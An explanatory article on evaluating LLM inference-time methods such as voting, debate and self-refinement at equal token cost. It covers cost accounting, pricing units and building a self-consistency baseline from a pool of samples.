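# Comparing LLM prompting and inference-time methods at equal token cost

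## Why an accuracy gain means little without its cost

A large language model is a program that takes in text and writes a continuation of it. Much of the work on getting better answers from these models leaves the trained model as it is and changes only how people phrase a question, how often they ask it, and what they do with the replies. Researchers call these procedures inference-time methods. Examples include taking a vote over several answers and having copies of a model argue with each other. Nearly all of these methods make the model process far more text than a single plain question would, which costs more money.

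*Sample More, Reflect Less* (Mirzaei, 2026) tested Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, on 150 grade-school maths questions. The model got 72.0% right when it answered each question once with its reasoning written out. A debate among three copies of the model got 74.0%. The debate generated 2,539 tokens per question and the single answer 292, so getting three more answers right (111 against 108) took about 8.7 times as many tokens.

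### Basic terms

A token is the unit of text that models read and write and that vendors bill for. It can be a short word, part of a longer word, or a punctuation mark. The prompt is the text given to the model, usually a question with some instructions and sometimes a few worked examples. A model call consists of one prompt and the model's reply.

Models write one token at a time. At each step the model gives every possible next token a score z, and the software draws one with probability proportional to exp(z/T), where T is the sampling temperature. As T approaches 0, the software always picks the highest-scoring token (greedy decoding), so repeated calls return essentially the same reply. At a temperature of 0.7, a common choice in the experiments below, repeated calls give different solutions. Any method that samples the same prompt several times depends on this variation.

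A chain of thought is step-by-step reasoning that the model writes before its final answer. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) elicited it by putting eight worked examples in the prompt, and accuracy on GSM8K more than doubled for the largest models tried. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) introduced GSM8K, the source of the 150 questions above. The dataset contains about 8,500 school word problems that take two to eight steps each.

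Accuracy is the share of questions a method answers correctly. If the method produces many answers to a question, only the one it returns counts. A more precise term for this is selected accuracy.

### The methods and their usual number of calls

Self-consistency samples several independent chains of thought and returns the most common final answer. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) reports that the method raised the GSM8K accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B from 56.5% with one call, a single greedy chain, to 74.4% with 40 calls per question. It works only when a program can check whether two answers are equal, as with numbers or multiple-choice letters.

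Best-of-N (called "Best-of-k" in *V-STaR* (2024)) also draws N answers, but a model or a scoring function picks the winner. A verifier is anything that accepts, rejects or scores an answer. Cobbe and colleagues drew 100 solutions and returned the one that a trained verifier scored highest. A simpler version skips this training and asks the model that generated the answers to choose among them, which takes nine calls for N = 8.

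A retry is a new attempt made after the previous one fails a check. The check may be a unit test, a trained scorer or another call to the model. The number of calls therefore varies by question, from one up to the cap the designer sets.

In self-refinement, the model drafts an answer, writes feedback on it and revises it. Each round of feedback and revision adds two calls to the one for the initial draft, so three rounds take seven calls. Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (*Self-Refine*, 2023) allowed up to four rounds and reported an average gain of about 20 points across seven tasks, but at most 0.2 points on maths.

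In Reflexion (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023), the model writes down what went wrong after a failed attempt, then tries again with its last few notes in the prompt. Mirzaei's version allows at most three retries and takes between one and ten calls.

Multi-agent debate runs several copies of a model, called agents. Each agent answers alone, then reads the others' answers and revises its own. *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023) mostly used three agents and two rounds. Mirzaei's debate with those settings takes nine calls, and the later calls have long prompts because each agent has to read the others' answers.

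Mixture-of-agents arranges models in layers. Each model after the first layer reads all the answers from the layer before it, and a single model in the last layer writes the final reply. The default design in *Mixture-of-Agents Enhances Large Language Model Capabilities* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) has three layers, with six models in each of the first two and one in the last, so each reply takes 13 calls.

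Oracle selection uses the correct answers to choose among attempts or to decide when to stop, which a user normally cannot do. It adds no calls of its own and can be an unnoticed part of any of the methods above. On the question-answering benchmark HotpotQA, for example, Shinn and colleagues decided whether Reflexion should try again by comparing each answer with the right one. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023) reports that self-correction raised GPT-3.5's accuracy on GSM8K from 75.9% to 84.3% when the correct labels were used to decide when to stop, but two rounds without them lowered it from 75.9% to 74.7%.

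### Two changes at once

Replacing one chain of thought with a debate changes the procedure and also increases the computation, often by a factor of five or ten. Either change could improve accuracy. Because of this compute confound, a comparison with a single call cannot show how much of a gain comes from the debate procedure.

For the opening case the missing number exists. Mirzaei worked out, from a pool of 16 sampled answers per question, what self-consistency scores when it spends the same 2,539 tokens as the debate: 79.2%. That figure is the equal-cost baseline, and with it the 2-point gain splits into two parts:

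74.0 − 72.0 = (79.2 − 72.0) + (74.0 − 79.2) = 7.2 − 5.2

With the extra tokens, plain voting raises accuracy by 7.2 points, from 72.0 to 79.2. Debate uses the same number of tokens but scores 74.0, which is 5.2 points lower than voting. That shortfall is uncertain with only 150 questions (95% interval −10.0 to −0.7), but comparing debate's 74.0 only with the original 72.0 would not reveal it.

Extra tokens raise accuracy only when they contain further reasoning or further attempts, and most inference-time methods add plenty of both. In an early control, Wei and colleagues prompted the model to write as many dots as there were characters in the equation needed to solve the problem, and then give the answer. Accuracy was about the same as when the model answered without reasoning.

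The original papers sometimes give enough detail to show the confound. Du and colleagues reported 77% on grade-school maths for a single agent, 81% for a majority vote over several agents and 85% for debate. Majority voting therefore achieved half of the eight-point gain without debate. The other half came with extra rounds of calls that the vote did not use. Each figure is also uncertain by roughly 4 points.

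The mixture-of-agents paper goes further with an ablation, a test that changes or removes one part of a method to see what it contributed, because it holds the number of calls fixed. It measures the win rate against GPT-4's answers, corrected for length. The win rate was 47.8% when the final writer received one draft from one model, 56.7% with six drafts from one model, and 61.3% with six drafts from six different models. Of the 13.5-point gain, 8.9 points came with more drafts from the same model and 4.6 with the variety of models, which was the idea under test. This split is far more informative than the total, although the six models differ in size, so equal calls do not mean equal cost.

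Madaan and colleagues tested whether Self-Refine improves answers "just because it generates more outputs". They sampled four answers without feedback, and people preferred the refined answer to all four. This is fair evidence that the feedback helps on tasks that people judge by preference. It is weaker evidence that Self-Refine is better at equal token cost, because four rounds of refinement take nine calls with increasingly long prompts, while sampling four answers takes four calls with short prompts.

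### The budget comparison of June 2024

Wang, Jain and colleagues (2024) tested the complaint experimentally in *Reasoning in Token Economies*. They observed that papers on reasoning strategies used different datasets and rarely checked whether the baselines had matching costs. They tested seven strategies: self-consistency, debate, Reflexion, Tree of Thoughts and three variations on chain-of-thought prompting (make a plan first, split the problem into smaller ones, feed earlier answers back as hints). The main tests covered five datasets, three of them in maths, and the models ranged from Mistral-7B to GPT-4.

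Every strategy had the same limit of 20 queries or 10,000 tokens per question, counting both input and output tokens. Self-consistency could draw 20 samples. Debate could run six agents for three rounds (18 queries), and Reflexion could make ten attempts with nine reflections between them (19 queries).

Self-consistency usually did better than debate and Reflexion, and Reflexion did worst of the three. The exception was HotpotQA, where self-consistency only matched the other two and lost to a version of the plan-first prompt combined with voting. Self-consistency improved smoothly as its budget grew, while debate flattened out. On several models, debate and Reflexion got worse with more budget.

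In the first round of debate, six agents answer independently, just as in self-consistency with six samples, so the two curves coincide up to the sixth query. They diverge once the agents start reading each other's solutions, because agents that have read the same wrong solution tend to settle on it together. Wang and colleagues found that the entropy of the answers, a measure of how varied they are, fell from round to round.

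Independent samples do not have that problem, and a small model in the same paper shows why voting over them pays. Suppose each attempt at a question is right with probability p, and suppose there is only one wrong answer to give. A majority over an odd number n of attempts is then right with probability

P(n) = Σ C(n, k) · p^k · (1 − p)^(n − k), summed over k from (n + 1)/2 to n.

If each independent attempt is right with probability 0.6, a majority vote is right 60% of the time with one attempt, 64.8% with three and 68.3% with five, and its accuracy keeps rising towards 100% as attempts are added. If the probability is 0.4, accuracy falls from 40% to 35.2% and then 31.7%. Voting therefore amplifies whatever the model already tends to answer, and it raises overall accuracy on a dataset where the model is more often right than wrong. (Real wrong answers usually scatter over many values, so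 the right one can win with less than half the votes.) This gain comes purely from asking the model again, but it is attributed to the method when several calls are compared with one.

Tree of Thoughts did best against voting, though only on one task, Game of 24, a puzzle in which the player combines four numbers by arithmetic to make 24. At each step of a solution, the model proposes several next steps and scores them, and the method drops those that look poor. With GPT-4, its top answer was correct on 74% of 100 puzzles, compared with 17% for sampling 100 chains of thought per puzzle and choosing one answer from them. The simpler strategies levelled off early, so a larger budget would not have closed the gap.

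Wang and colleagues report that with GPT-3.5 the tree did considerably worse than self-consistency, but their appendix shows that the result depends on how answers are scored. If a puzzle counts as solved when any of the answers is right, repeated chains of thought solve 46% of puzzles and the tree solves 35%. If only the top answer counts, the tree solves 25% and repeated chains of thought solve 4%. The 46% is oracle accuracy, the share of questions for which at least one attempt is correct, and a user can reach it only with some way of telling which attempt is correct. That is possible on this puzzle, since a few lines of code can check whether an expression equals 24. With GPT-4, the tree scores higher on both measures.

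The study's weak point is its small size. Each dataset contributed 100 questions, and each result is a single figure without error bars. Mirzaei estimates, from the spread in his own paired data, that a 95% interval on 100 questions would extend 3 to 8 points either side of a measured difference, and many of the gaps are smaller than that. The broad pattern is more believable than any one ranking because it recurs across several models and datasets.

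Newer studies with matched budgets have found much the same, with exceptions. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) compared one agent with five multi-agent designs at equal numbers of reasoning tokens, on questions that need facts from several documents. The single agent matched or beat them unless something had degraded its use of the context. In *From Apparent Search Gains to Selection Failures* (2026), a tree search on workflow planning returned 131 correct plans out of 183, and a control with matched prompts returned 129, both at about 242,000 tokens a task. But *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* (2026) describes a way of reweighting votes that needed fewer tokens than plain majority voting to reach 99% of the improvement that voting can deliver, in 11 of 12 combinations of model and benchmark.

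### Two questions a comparison can answer

"Does debate work?" can be a question about the mechanism, namely whether reading other agents' answers does anything that further independent attempts would not. To test this, an experimenter varies that one ingredient and keeps as much else as possible the same, as in the row of dots or the six drafts from one model. Du and colleagues offer some evidence of this kind for debate. In some cases, every agent began with a wrong answer and the group still ended on the right one, a result that a vote over those first answers could not have produced.

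For someone with a fixed budget, the question is whether the method gives more correct answers than anything else the same money would buy. In the opening case, the debate used 2,247 more tokens per question than the single chain and gained 2 points, or about 112,000 extra tokens for each additional correct answer. Voting with the same number of tokens as the debate needed only about 31,000 extra tokens for each additional correct answer.

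A method can improve accuracy without being the best use of the tokens it consumes. Debate may well fix some errors that voting cannot, but it is still a worse use of tokens if voting would have fixed more errors with the same number. Someone paying for the tokens has no reason to care whether a gain came from a clever idea or from repetition. Self-consistency is nearly all repetition, and it is often the best method available.

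Two versions of the same method can also differ in cost. Wang and colleagues ran Tree of Thoughts on the 100 puzzles with GPT-4 both proposing and scoring the steps. They solved 76%, counting a puzzle as solved if any answer was correct, for $159.87 at August 2023 prices. When the cheaper GPT-3.5 scored the steps instead, they solved 72% for $33.53. GPT-4 was the better scorer, but whether it was worth using depends on whether solving four more puzzles justifies spending another $126.

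Whether a method is worth its tokens also depends on the alternatives available for the task. Voting needs answers that can match exactly, and two summaries of the same article hardly ever do. As Mirzaei notes, open-ended writing therefore rules out voting, the strongest alternative to self-criticism, and leaves only weaker ones, such as picking one sample arbitrarily. A method that does worse than voting on GSM8K may still be the best use of the tokens for a letter or a report.

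## Counting what a method costs

Comparing methods at equal cost requires measuring the cost of each one. A method's cost is the total number of tokens in all the model calls it makes for a question, from the first prompt to the returned answer, averaged over all the questions. Dividing that average by the average for a stated baseline, such as one chain of thought per question, gives the method's cost multiplier. Most mistakes come from leaving out calls or tokens.

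### What belongs in the sum

A method's cost includes every call it makes, even those whose output the user never sees, such as plans, critiques, judges' verdicts and discarded candidates. It also includes the hidden reasoning tokens that many current models write before their visible answer, which vendors generally bill at the output price.

This overhead can determine which method performs better. *Thinking Costs Tokens* (Nolasque, Grey et al., 2026) used 1,000 questions about financial reports to compare a single call with a system that plans, drafts and checks its answers. Every prompt and reply counted toward a fixed token budget, with input tokens given less weight because they are cheaper. With a budget of 1,000 tokens, the system's planning step left no room for an answer, and it got 0.1% of the questions right, compared with 18% for the single call. With 1,500 tokens, the system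 got 24% right and the single call 20.6%.

The total also includes failed attempts. A call that reaches its token limit before giving an answer still costs money, as does one whose answer the grading program cannot read. In *The Price of Thinking*, Moon (2026) sorted calls into five outcomes: correct, wrong, no answer because the limit ran out, no answer for another reason, and provider failure. Moon kept wrong and missing answers in the cost total because the buyer had paid for them. Some published figures leave out failed attempts. For example, one result in *h1* (2026), a paper on automated theorem proving, takes the best of six attempts but counts only the cost of successful ones. If six equally long attempts produce one proof, the cost reported this way is a sixth of the actual cost.

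The token count for a method that corrects an earlier answer must include the tokens used to generate that answer. *Think Again or Think Longer?* (2026) therefore reports the tokens of the added step separately from the total, which includes the first attempt. A 200-token correction to a 300-token answer uses at least 500 tokens in total.

Tool output is easy to undercount because a model usually processes it more than once. An agent (a model that works through a task in many steps with tools such as a search engine) normally sends its whole history with each new call. If a search returns 5,000 tokens and the agent then makes ten more calls, that search adds 50,000 input tokens to the total.

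Some costs come from the experiment rather than the method. The clearest example is grading the final answers against the answer key, which a user would never pay for. *Ask Your Advisor* (2026) used a model to play the customer in a customer-service benchmark, and the model's 24,826 calls cost $48.26. In real use, an actual customer would fill that role, so costs like this should be listed separately.

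The opposite error is to leave reused answers out of a method's token count. Experimenters often generate one pool of answers and use it to test several methods. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) reused stored responses this way in *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?*, but they counted every call that each method would have needed on its own.

### Budget caps are not costs

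Many papers give two methods the same limit and call the comparison fair. What the methods actually spend can be very different. Yang and colleagues capped two methods at four times the output allowance of a single attempt. One method critiqued its answer and revised it if necessary, and the other wrote three answers and had the model choose. On programming problems with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, the first cost about 1.3 times as much as a single attempt and the second about 5.9 times. (The ratio can exceed four because a single attempt rarely used its full allowance.)

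*Can AI Scientists Coordinate at Runtime?* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap in systems that use several agents for research tasks. Under matched ceilings, extra coordination raised EvoScientist's input from 11.5 million to 38.6 million tokens per task and its estimated cost from about $15 to $52, but its score barely changed.

A low measured cost can be a sign that a method broke. Yang and colleagues tried methods that draft several plans for an office task and carry out the best one. With the model MiniMax M2.5, some stage failed on as many as 159 of the 160 tasks. The mean cost fell from 9.4 cents to 0.2 cents or less, and accuracy fell from 11.9% to below 1%.

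### The cost formula

Vendors charge different prices for reading and writing, so a money figure has to keep them apart. For each call, let F be the fresh input tokens, K the cached input tokens and O the output tokens, including hidden reasoning. With p for the matching price per token, the cost of answering one question is

cost = Σ (p_F · F + p_K · K + p_O · O) + tool fees,

where the sum runs over all calls for that question. Tool fees cover things like a charge per web search.

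Cached input is text at the start of a prompt that the provider has processed recently and can reuse, so it costs less than fresh input. For prompts of up to 200,000 tokens, *h1* lists Gemini 3.1 Pro at $2.00 per million fresh input tokens, $0.20 for cached input and $12.00 for output. For longer prompts, *Ask Your Advisor* lists $4.00, $0.40 and $18.00. Some providers also charge for storing text in the cache, which adds a fourth term to the formula.

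Caching matters most for agents. At a fresh price of $2 per million tokens, the 50,000 tokens from the search example cost 10 cents. If the last nine readings come from a cache at a tenth of that price, the total falls to 1.9 cents. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) breaks down a coding agent's token use and spending at low reasoning effort, using Kimi K3's list prices. Cached input made up 89.9% of the tokens but 26.8% of the spending, while output made up 3.6% of the tokens but 53.6% of the spending, so the total token count is a very poor guide to what such an agent costs.

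### A worked example: best-of-8

Take a model that charges $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. One call reads a 400-token question and writes a 300-token solution:

- input: 400 × $2 / 1,000,000 = $0.0008
- output: 300 × $10 / 1,000,000 = $0.0030
- total: $0.0038

Best-of-8 makes that call eight times, which takes 3,200 input tokens and 2,400 output tokens. The judge then reads the question and all eight solutions, another 2,800 input tokens, and writes 50 tokens to name the winner. The whole method reads 6,000 tokens and writes 2,450:

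- input: 6,000 × $2 / 1,000,000 = $0.0120
- output: 2,450 × $10 / 1,000,000 = $0.0245
- total: $0.0365

Best-of-8 therefore uses 2,450 / 300 = 8.2 times as many output tokens as one call and 8,450 / 700 = 12.1 times as many total tokens, and it costs 0.0365 / 0.0038 = 9.6 times as much in dollars. The ratios differ because the judge takes a long input and generates a short output, so it accounts for 2% of the output tokens but 17% of the dollar cost. On real tasks, Yang and colleagues found that replacing the judge with a vote saved 12–21% of the cost in mathematics, and running the public test examples instead saved 12–49% in programming.

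The unit also determines how strong the baseline is. A vote over N answers uses N times as many tokens as a single call, so best-of-8 has to beat a vote over about eight answers if the unit is output tokens, but about twelve if it is total tokens.

The example counts the question as input eight times before the judge reads it. If one request returns all eight solutions and the provider charges for their shared question once, the input falls from 6,000 tokens to 3,200, and the total is $0.0309, or 8.1 times one call. If the provider instead charges a tenth of the normal price for the seven repeats, the total is 8.3 times one call. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) uses the first convention for one of its estimates, counting a prompt once and adding the output of its 16 completions. This is reasonable if the user's setup works that way, but the same discount must then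 apply to the voting baseline, whose answers also share a prompt.

Hidden reasoning can outweigh all of these costs. If the judge generates 1,000 hidden reasoning tokens before its 50-token verdict, the total rises to $0.0465 and the multiplier to 12.2.

### Choosing a unit

| Unit | Best-of-8 against one call | What the unit leaves out | What it favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output tokens | 8.2 | everything the model reads | judges, debates, agents with long prompts |
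| Total tokens | 12.1 | the lower price of input | long reasoning from a short prompt |
| Dollars | 9.6 | delay, and any cost the vendor absorbs | cheap models, cached text |
| Calls | 9 | the length of each call | a few long calls |
| Floating-point operations | about 12.1 | memory limits and vendors' margins | small models |
| Elapsed time, candidates in parallel | about 1.2 | the amount of work | voting, best-of-N |

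Counting only output tokens means treating input as free, and counting total tokens means treating input as priced the same as output. Without caching, the dollar multiplier falls between the multipliers from these two counts as long as input costs less than output. In the opening case, Mirzaei's figure of 8.7 for debate covers only generated tokens and leaves out debate's long prompts, so the dollar multiplier would probably be higher.

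Nolasque and colleagues used a compromise they call output-equivalent tokens. Their model cost $0.75 per million input tokens and $4.50 per million output tokens, so they counted an input token as 0.17 of an output token. In the worked example, the weight would be 0.2. One call would come to 380 output-equivalent tokens and best-of-8 to 3,650, or 9.6 times as many, which is the same multiplier as in dollars.

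Calls are easy to count but vary widely in size. In *Organizing LLM Inference for Aggregate Predictions from Behavioral Data* (Gupta and Kamble, 2026), models predicted how often shoppers would buy each of 1,000 products. Judging 80 browsing sessions per product one at a time took 80,000 calls, and putting 40 sessions into each prompt took 2,000. Both approaches processed 80,000 session records. The larger prompts only reduced how often the instructions were repeated, so token use fell by far less than 40-fold.

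Floating-point operations (FLOPs) are the individual arithmetic steps in a computation. They make it possible to compare models of different sizes without using anyone's prices. A common estimate is

FLOPs ≈ 2 × active parameters × tokens,

where the active parameters are the model's internal weights that take part in processing each token. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026), a paper by the company DatologyAI about its own models, applies the estimate to output tokens alone. On that basis, a model with 4 billion parameters that writes 1,284 tokens performs about 10 trillion operations. The formula ignores attention, the part of the computation that relates each token to the earlier ones and whose cost grows with the square of the text's length. It also ignores the time the chips spend moving data, so it is roughest for long texts and very large models. In the best-of-8 example,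 counting input as well, the multiplier is 12.1 if the model processes the question afresh for every candidate and 8.1 if the candidates share that work.

Elapsed time depends on which calls can run at once. The eight candidates can, so the user waits for the slowest of them and then for the judge. If each candidate has 300 tokens and the judge writes 50, the user waits for 350 tokens, compared with 300 for a single call and 2,450 if the same calls ran one at a time. *Mid-Harness* (2026) measures this by adding up the longest output in each parallel stage, and it counts total output separately. Parallel hardware doesn't speed up self-refinement, because each critique needs the draft before it, so three rounds take seven calls in a row. A nine-call debate among three agents takes only three stages. Retries also have to wait for the check that rejects the previous attempt.

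Measured times are less reliable than they look. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, ran many evaluations at once and warn that delays from vendors' rate limits could distort their timings. A test of response time needs to run under the traffic conditions that users will face.

For a scientific question about one fixed model, such as whether debate adds anything to independent attempts, it is safest to report input and output tokens separately so that readers can apply their own weights. FLOPs suit comparisons across open models of known size. A buyer needs the cost in dollars at current prices, and the elapsed time if someone is waiting for the answer. Summary ratios such as cost per correct answer can be calculated later, since they depend on these measurements.

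### Costs paid once

Some methods cost money to set up. Tuning a prompt can take thousands of trial calls, and training a verifier takes data and computing time. If setup costs S, running the method costs c per question, and it is used on M questions, the full cost per question is c + S/M.

Suppose that tuning a prompt costs $50. Spread over 10,000 questions, this adds $0.005 to each, more than the whole $0.0038 call in the worked example. Over a million questions, it adds only $0.00005. The right M is the number of questions the user expects to ask before the model or the task changes and the prompt needs retuning. A report should give S and c separately, because dividing S by the size of the test set usually makes the method look far too expensive, and leaving S out makes the tuning look free.

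### Why list prices mislead across models

For a single model, the price list converts token counts directly into money. When two models are compared, the one with the lower price per token often costs more to use. *The Price Reversal Phenomenon* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared the ranking of eight models by list price with their ranking by actual cost. In the first version (March 2026), which covered nine tasks, the model with the lower list price cost more in 21.8% of the comparisons between two models on a task. In the May 2026 revision, which covered twelve tasks, the share was 32%.

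The data in the March version show how this happens. Gemini 3 Flash cost $3 per million output tokens and GPT-5.2 cost $14, but over all nine tasks Gemini used 208.7 million reasoning tokens and GPT-5.2 used 34.1 million. Gemini's reasoning tokens therefore cost $626, compared with $477 for GPT-5.2's, and Gemini's total bill was 22% higher. When Chen and colleagues set the price of reasoning tokens to zero, the average number of reversals per task fell from 6.1 to 1.8 out of 28 pairs.

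The largest reversal, 28-fold, is less impressive because it compares Gemini 3 Flash with Claude Haiku 4.5, which ran without extended reasoning. On the same task, the gap between Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.2, which both used reasoning, was still 6.2-fold. The study also analyses cost separately from accuracy, so it cannot show whether the extra tokens were worth their cost.

The number of tokens a model uses on the same question can vary widely between runs. Chen and colleagues ran three models six times on each of 60 competition maths problems. On average, the run with the most reasoning tokens used 2.6 times as many as the run with the fewest. The largest ratio was 9.7, with GPT-5 Mini. A single trial call is therefore a poor estimate of a method's token use, which should be reported with error bars, as accuracy should.

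Token counts are also not comparable across vendors, because different model families use different tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens. If one tokenizer splits a page into 20% more tokens than another, the page costs 8% more even at a 10% lower price per token. *The Price of Thought* (2026) avoids adding up token counts across providers for this kind of reason.

Whether cost is measured in tokens or dollars can change which models look efficient. Kapoor and colleagues ran 21,730 agent attempts with nine models on nine benchmarks. For each benchmark they drew a cost-accuracy frontier, the set of options that no other option matches or beats on both cost and accuracy. Claude Opus 4.1 was on the frontier in three of its eight benchmarks when cost was measured in tokens, but in only one when it was measured in dollars. Opus 4.1 cost $15 per million input tokens and $75 per million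 output tokens, while GPT-5 cost $1.25 and $10. The token frontier is more useful for studying how efficiently models reason, but people paying to use the models would want the dollar frontier.

### Prices change

Results measured in dollars also go out of date. Kapoor and colleagues used prices from 24 September 2025 and note that the price of OpenAI's o3 had dropped by 80% since its release. Epoch AI, a research organisation, found in data up to early 2025 that the price of reaching a given benchmark score fell by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the score.

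Newer models can cost more to use than older ones. According to The Decoder, a news site, the testing firm Artificial Analysis found that its benchmarks cost 5.5 times as much to run on Gemini 3.5 Flash as on the previous Flash model. The new model used so many tokens on agent tasks that the total cost was higher than for Google's pricier Pro model. Prices can also depend on the time of day. Yang and colleagues calculated the cost of using DeepSeek's model at its peak rate, which is about twice the off-peak rate.

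A price change can reverse which of two methods is cheaper, even when the model's output stays the same. In the worked example, a vote over ten answers uses 4,000 input tokens and 3,000 output tokens, so it costs $0.0380, slightly more than best-of-8 at $0.0365. Best-of-8 uses 2,000 more input tokens and 550 fewer output tokens, so the two cost the same when an output token costs 2,000 / 550 ≈ 3.6 times as much as an input token. If the output price falls from $10 to $6 per million tokens, the ratio falls to 3 and the vote becomes cheaper, at $0.0260 against $0.0267.

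*Think or Remember* (2026) derives a break-even price of this kind for any fixed set of recorded responses. New prices can be applied to existing records, but a new model requires new runs because it will write different amounts of text.

### What a run log must store

Averages in a finished paper are not enough to recompute a cost. The log needs one row per attempted call, with these fields:

- **Identity:** the question, the method, the call's role (draft, critique, judge and so on), and a unique identifier for the attempt. In the billing scheme of *Where Did My Tokens Go?* (2026), the software assigns the identifier itself, so calls that the provider never accepted still leave a trace.
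- **Model and settings:** the provider, the model requested and the model that actually answered, the temperature, the token limit, and the reasoning effort, including whether the request left it out. Moon found that three GPT-5.6 models then used medium effort, while the documented default for Claude Fable 5 was high.
- **Tokens:** fresh input, cached input, text written to the cache, visible output and hidden reasoning.
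- **Tools:** each tool used, its fee, and the length of the text it returned.
- **Time and outcome:** start and end times, which calls ran in parallel, why the model stopped, and whether the answer was correct, wrong, unreadable or missing.
- **Money:** the price list with its date, the tier or time-of-day rate, and the charge that the provider reported.

Providers define the token fields differently. *Ask Your Advisor* could reproduce the charges for its 106,662 priced calls only by adding reasoning tokens to the reported completion tokens. For the OpenAI model in *Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026), a study of legal documents, the completion count already included reasoning tokens, so adding them would have counted them twice. Similarly, the input count may or may not include cached tokens.

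Studies should report missing usage data as missing. *Same Scores, Different Decisions* had usage data for 359 of 360 attempts in one test and labelled the sum a known subtotal. But when a cache count was missing, it assumed that no tokens were cached, which overstates the cost if the provider gave a discount. *Ask Your Advisor* handled this better by reporting such counts as unavailable.

The last check is to compare the log with the bill. Moon recalculated the cost of every call from the token counts and dated prices, then compared each provider's total, to the nearest cent, with the change in the account balance.

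## Building the equal-cost baseline from repeated sampling

Once a method's token cost is known, the next step is to find out what a simple method achieves at the same cost. Self-consistency is the usual choice because it can use almost any budget by making more independent attempts at the same question. Its accuracy therefore varies with cost, forming a curve with one point for each number of votes N. A method is worth its cost only if its accuracy is above that curve.

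Self-consistency also has few settings to tune and is hard to beat. *Think Deep, Think Fast* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compared it with best-of-N, mixture-of-agents and repeated revision on maths and science questions. For two reasoning models (models trained to write long chains of thought before they answer), almost every other method scored below self-consistency. The main exception was Llama-3.3-70B, which has no such training. With that model, revision beat self-consistency on all the tasks, although the team ran the revision methods only once because of their cost.

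### When voting helps

Suppose again that a question has only two possible answers and that each attempt is right with probability p. Start with an odd number of votes, n = 2m − 1, and add two more. The new votes can change the outcome only if the count stood at m to m − 1. If the right answer was ahead, both new votes must be wrong to overturn it. If the wrong answer was ahead, both must be right. The difference between the two probabilities is the change in accuracy:

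P(n + 2) − P(n) = C(n, m) · p^m · (1 − p)^m · (2p − 1)

Only the last factor can be negative, so extra votes help when p is above one half and hurt when it is below. The gains shrink as votes are added. At p = 0.6, going from one vote to three adds 4.8 percentage points, while going from 13 to 15 adds 1.6.

| Questions in the set | 1 vote | 5 votes | 15 votes | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All with p = 0.6 | 60.0% | 68.3% | 78.7% | 100% |
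| All with p = 0.4 | 40.0% | 31.7% | 21.3% | 0% |
| 70% with p = 0.6, 30% with p = 0.4 | 54.0% | 57.3% | 61.5% | 70% |
| 80% with p = 0.9, 20% with p = 0.2 | 76.0% | 80.5% | 80.1% | 80% |

Real benchmarks mix questions with many values of p. Voting pushes accuracy on each question towards 100% or 0%, so accuracy on the whole set levels off at the share of questions where the right answer is the model's most common one. It levels off quickly if most questions are very easy or very hard, as in the last row, and slowly if p is near one half for many of them. Wang and colleagues modelled p with a beta distribution, a flexible curve over the values from 0 to 1, and got the same smooth rise to a plateau as in their experiments.

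On some benchmarks, accuracy plateaus very early. *OptScale* (2025) reports that a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model scored 93.4% on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition maths problems, with both 8 votes (about 22,000 tokens per question) and 64 votes (about 175,000 tokens). On the AIME 2025 competition problems, Llama-3.1-8B scored 0% at every N from 8 to 64, because voting doesn't help a model that almost never finds the right answer.

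Voting is more accurate than the table suggests when the wrong answers differ from one another, because the correct answer then needs only to be the most common. In *Which Answers Agree?*, Gui, Chen and Shen (2026) give an example in which eight of 20 stored answers are correct and the vote uses nine of the 20, drawn at random. The vote is right 20.5% of the time if the 12 wrong answers are all the same and 97.8% of the time if they are all different. Across 104 combinations of model and benchmark, voting accuracy was a median of 5.8 points higher than the share of votes in which more than half the answers were correct.

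The number of votes a question needs depends on the gap between the probabilities of its two most common answers. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *BARS* that, when there are only two answers, the number of votes needed to reliably identify the most common one grows at least in proportion to the inverse square of that gap, so halving the gap requires about four times as many votes. If the most common answer is wrong, adding votes makes voting select it more consistently.

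When reasoning models miss a question, they are more likely to repeat the same wrong answer. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, ran two Qwen3 models with reasoning on and off. With the 8-billion-parameter model on MATH-500, two wrong answers to the same problem matched 51% of the time with reasoning on and 38% with it off. The rate rose in all ten comparisons. Going from one vote to eight on MATH-500 added 1.1 points for the reasoning models and 3.5 points for the others, but the reasoning models had fewer errors left to fix, and both groups gained about a quarter of the available improvement.

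### From a pool of answers to a curve

Running self-consistency separately for every N would be expensive. Mirzaei avoided this by generating one pool of answers and reusing it:

1. Sample K independent chains of thought for every question, and store the final answer and the cost of each. Mirzaei used K = 16. The whole pool must cost at least as much per question as the most expensive method under test.
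2. For a given N, draw N of the K chains at random without replacement. Take the most common answer, breaking ties at random, and add up the cost of those same N chains.
3. Repeat the draw many times (Mirzaei used 200) and average the accuracy and the cost, first for each question and then over all questions. This gives one point on the curve.
4. Do the same for other values of N. Mirzaei used 1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 8, 12 and 16.
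5. Find the two neighbouring points whose costs, c₁ and c₂, lie on either side of the tested method's mean cost c. With A₁ and A₂ for their accuracies, the equal-cost baseline is

A(c) = A₁ + (A₂ − A₁) · (c − c₁) / (c₂ − c₁)

6. Subtract A(c) from the method's accuracy on the same questions.

In the debate case, a sampled chain averaged 297 tokens, so eight votes used about 2,375 tokens and twelve used about 3,560. Debate used 2,539 tokens, about 14% of the way between those two totals. Interpolating between the scores for eight and twelve votes at that point gives voting 79.2%, which is 5.2 points higher than debate.

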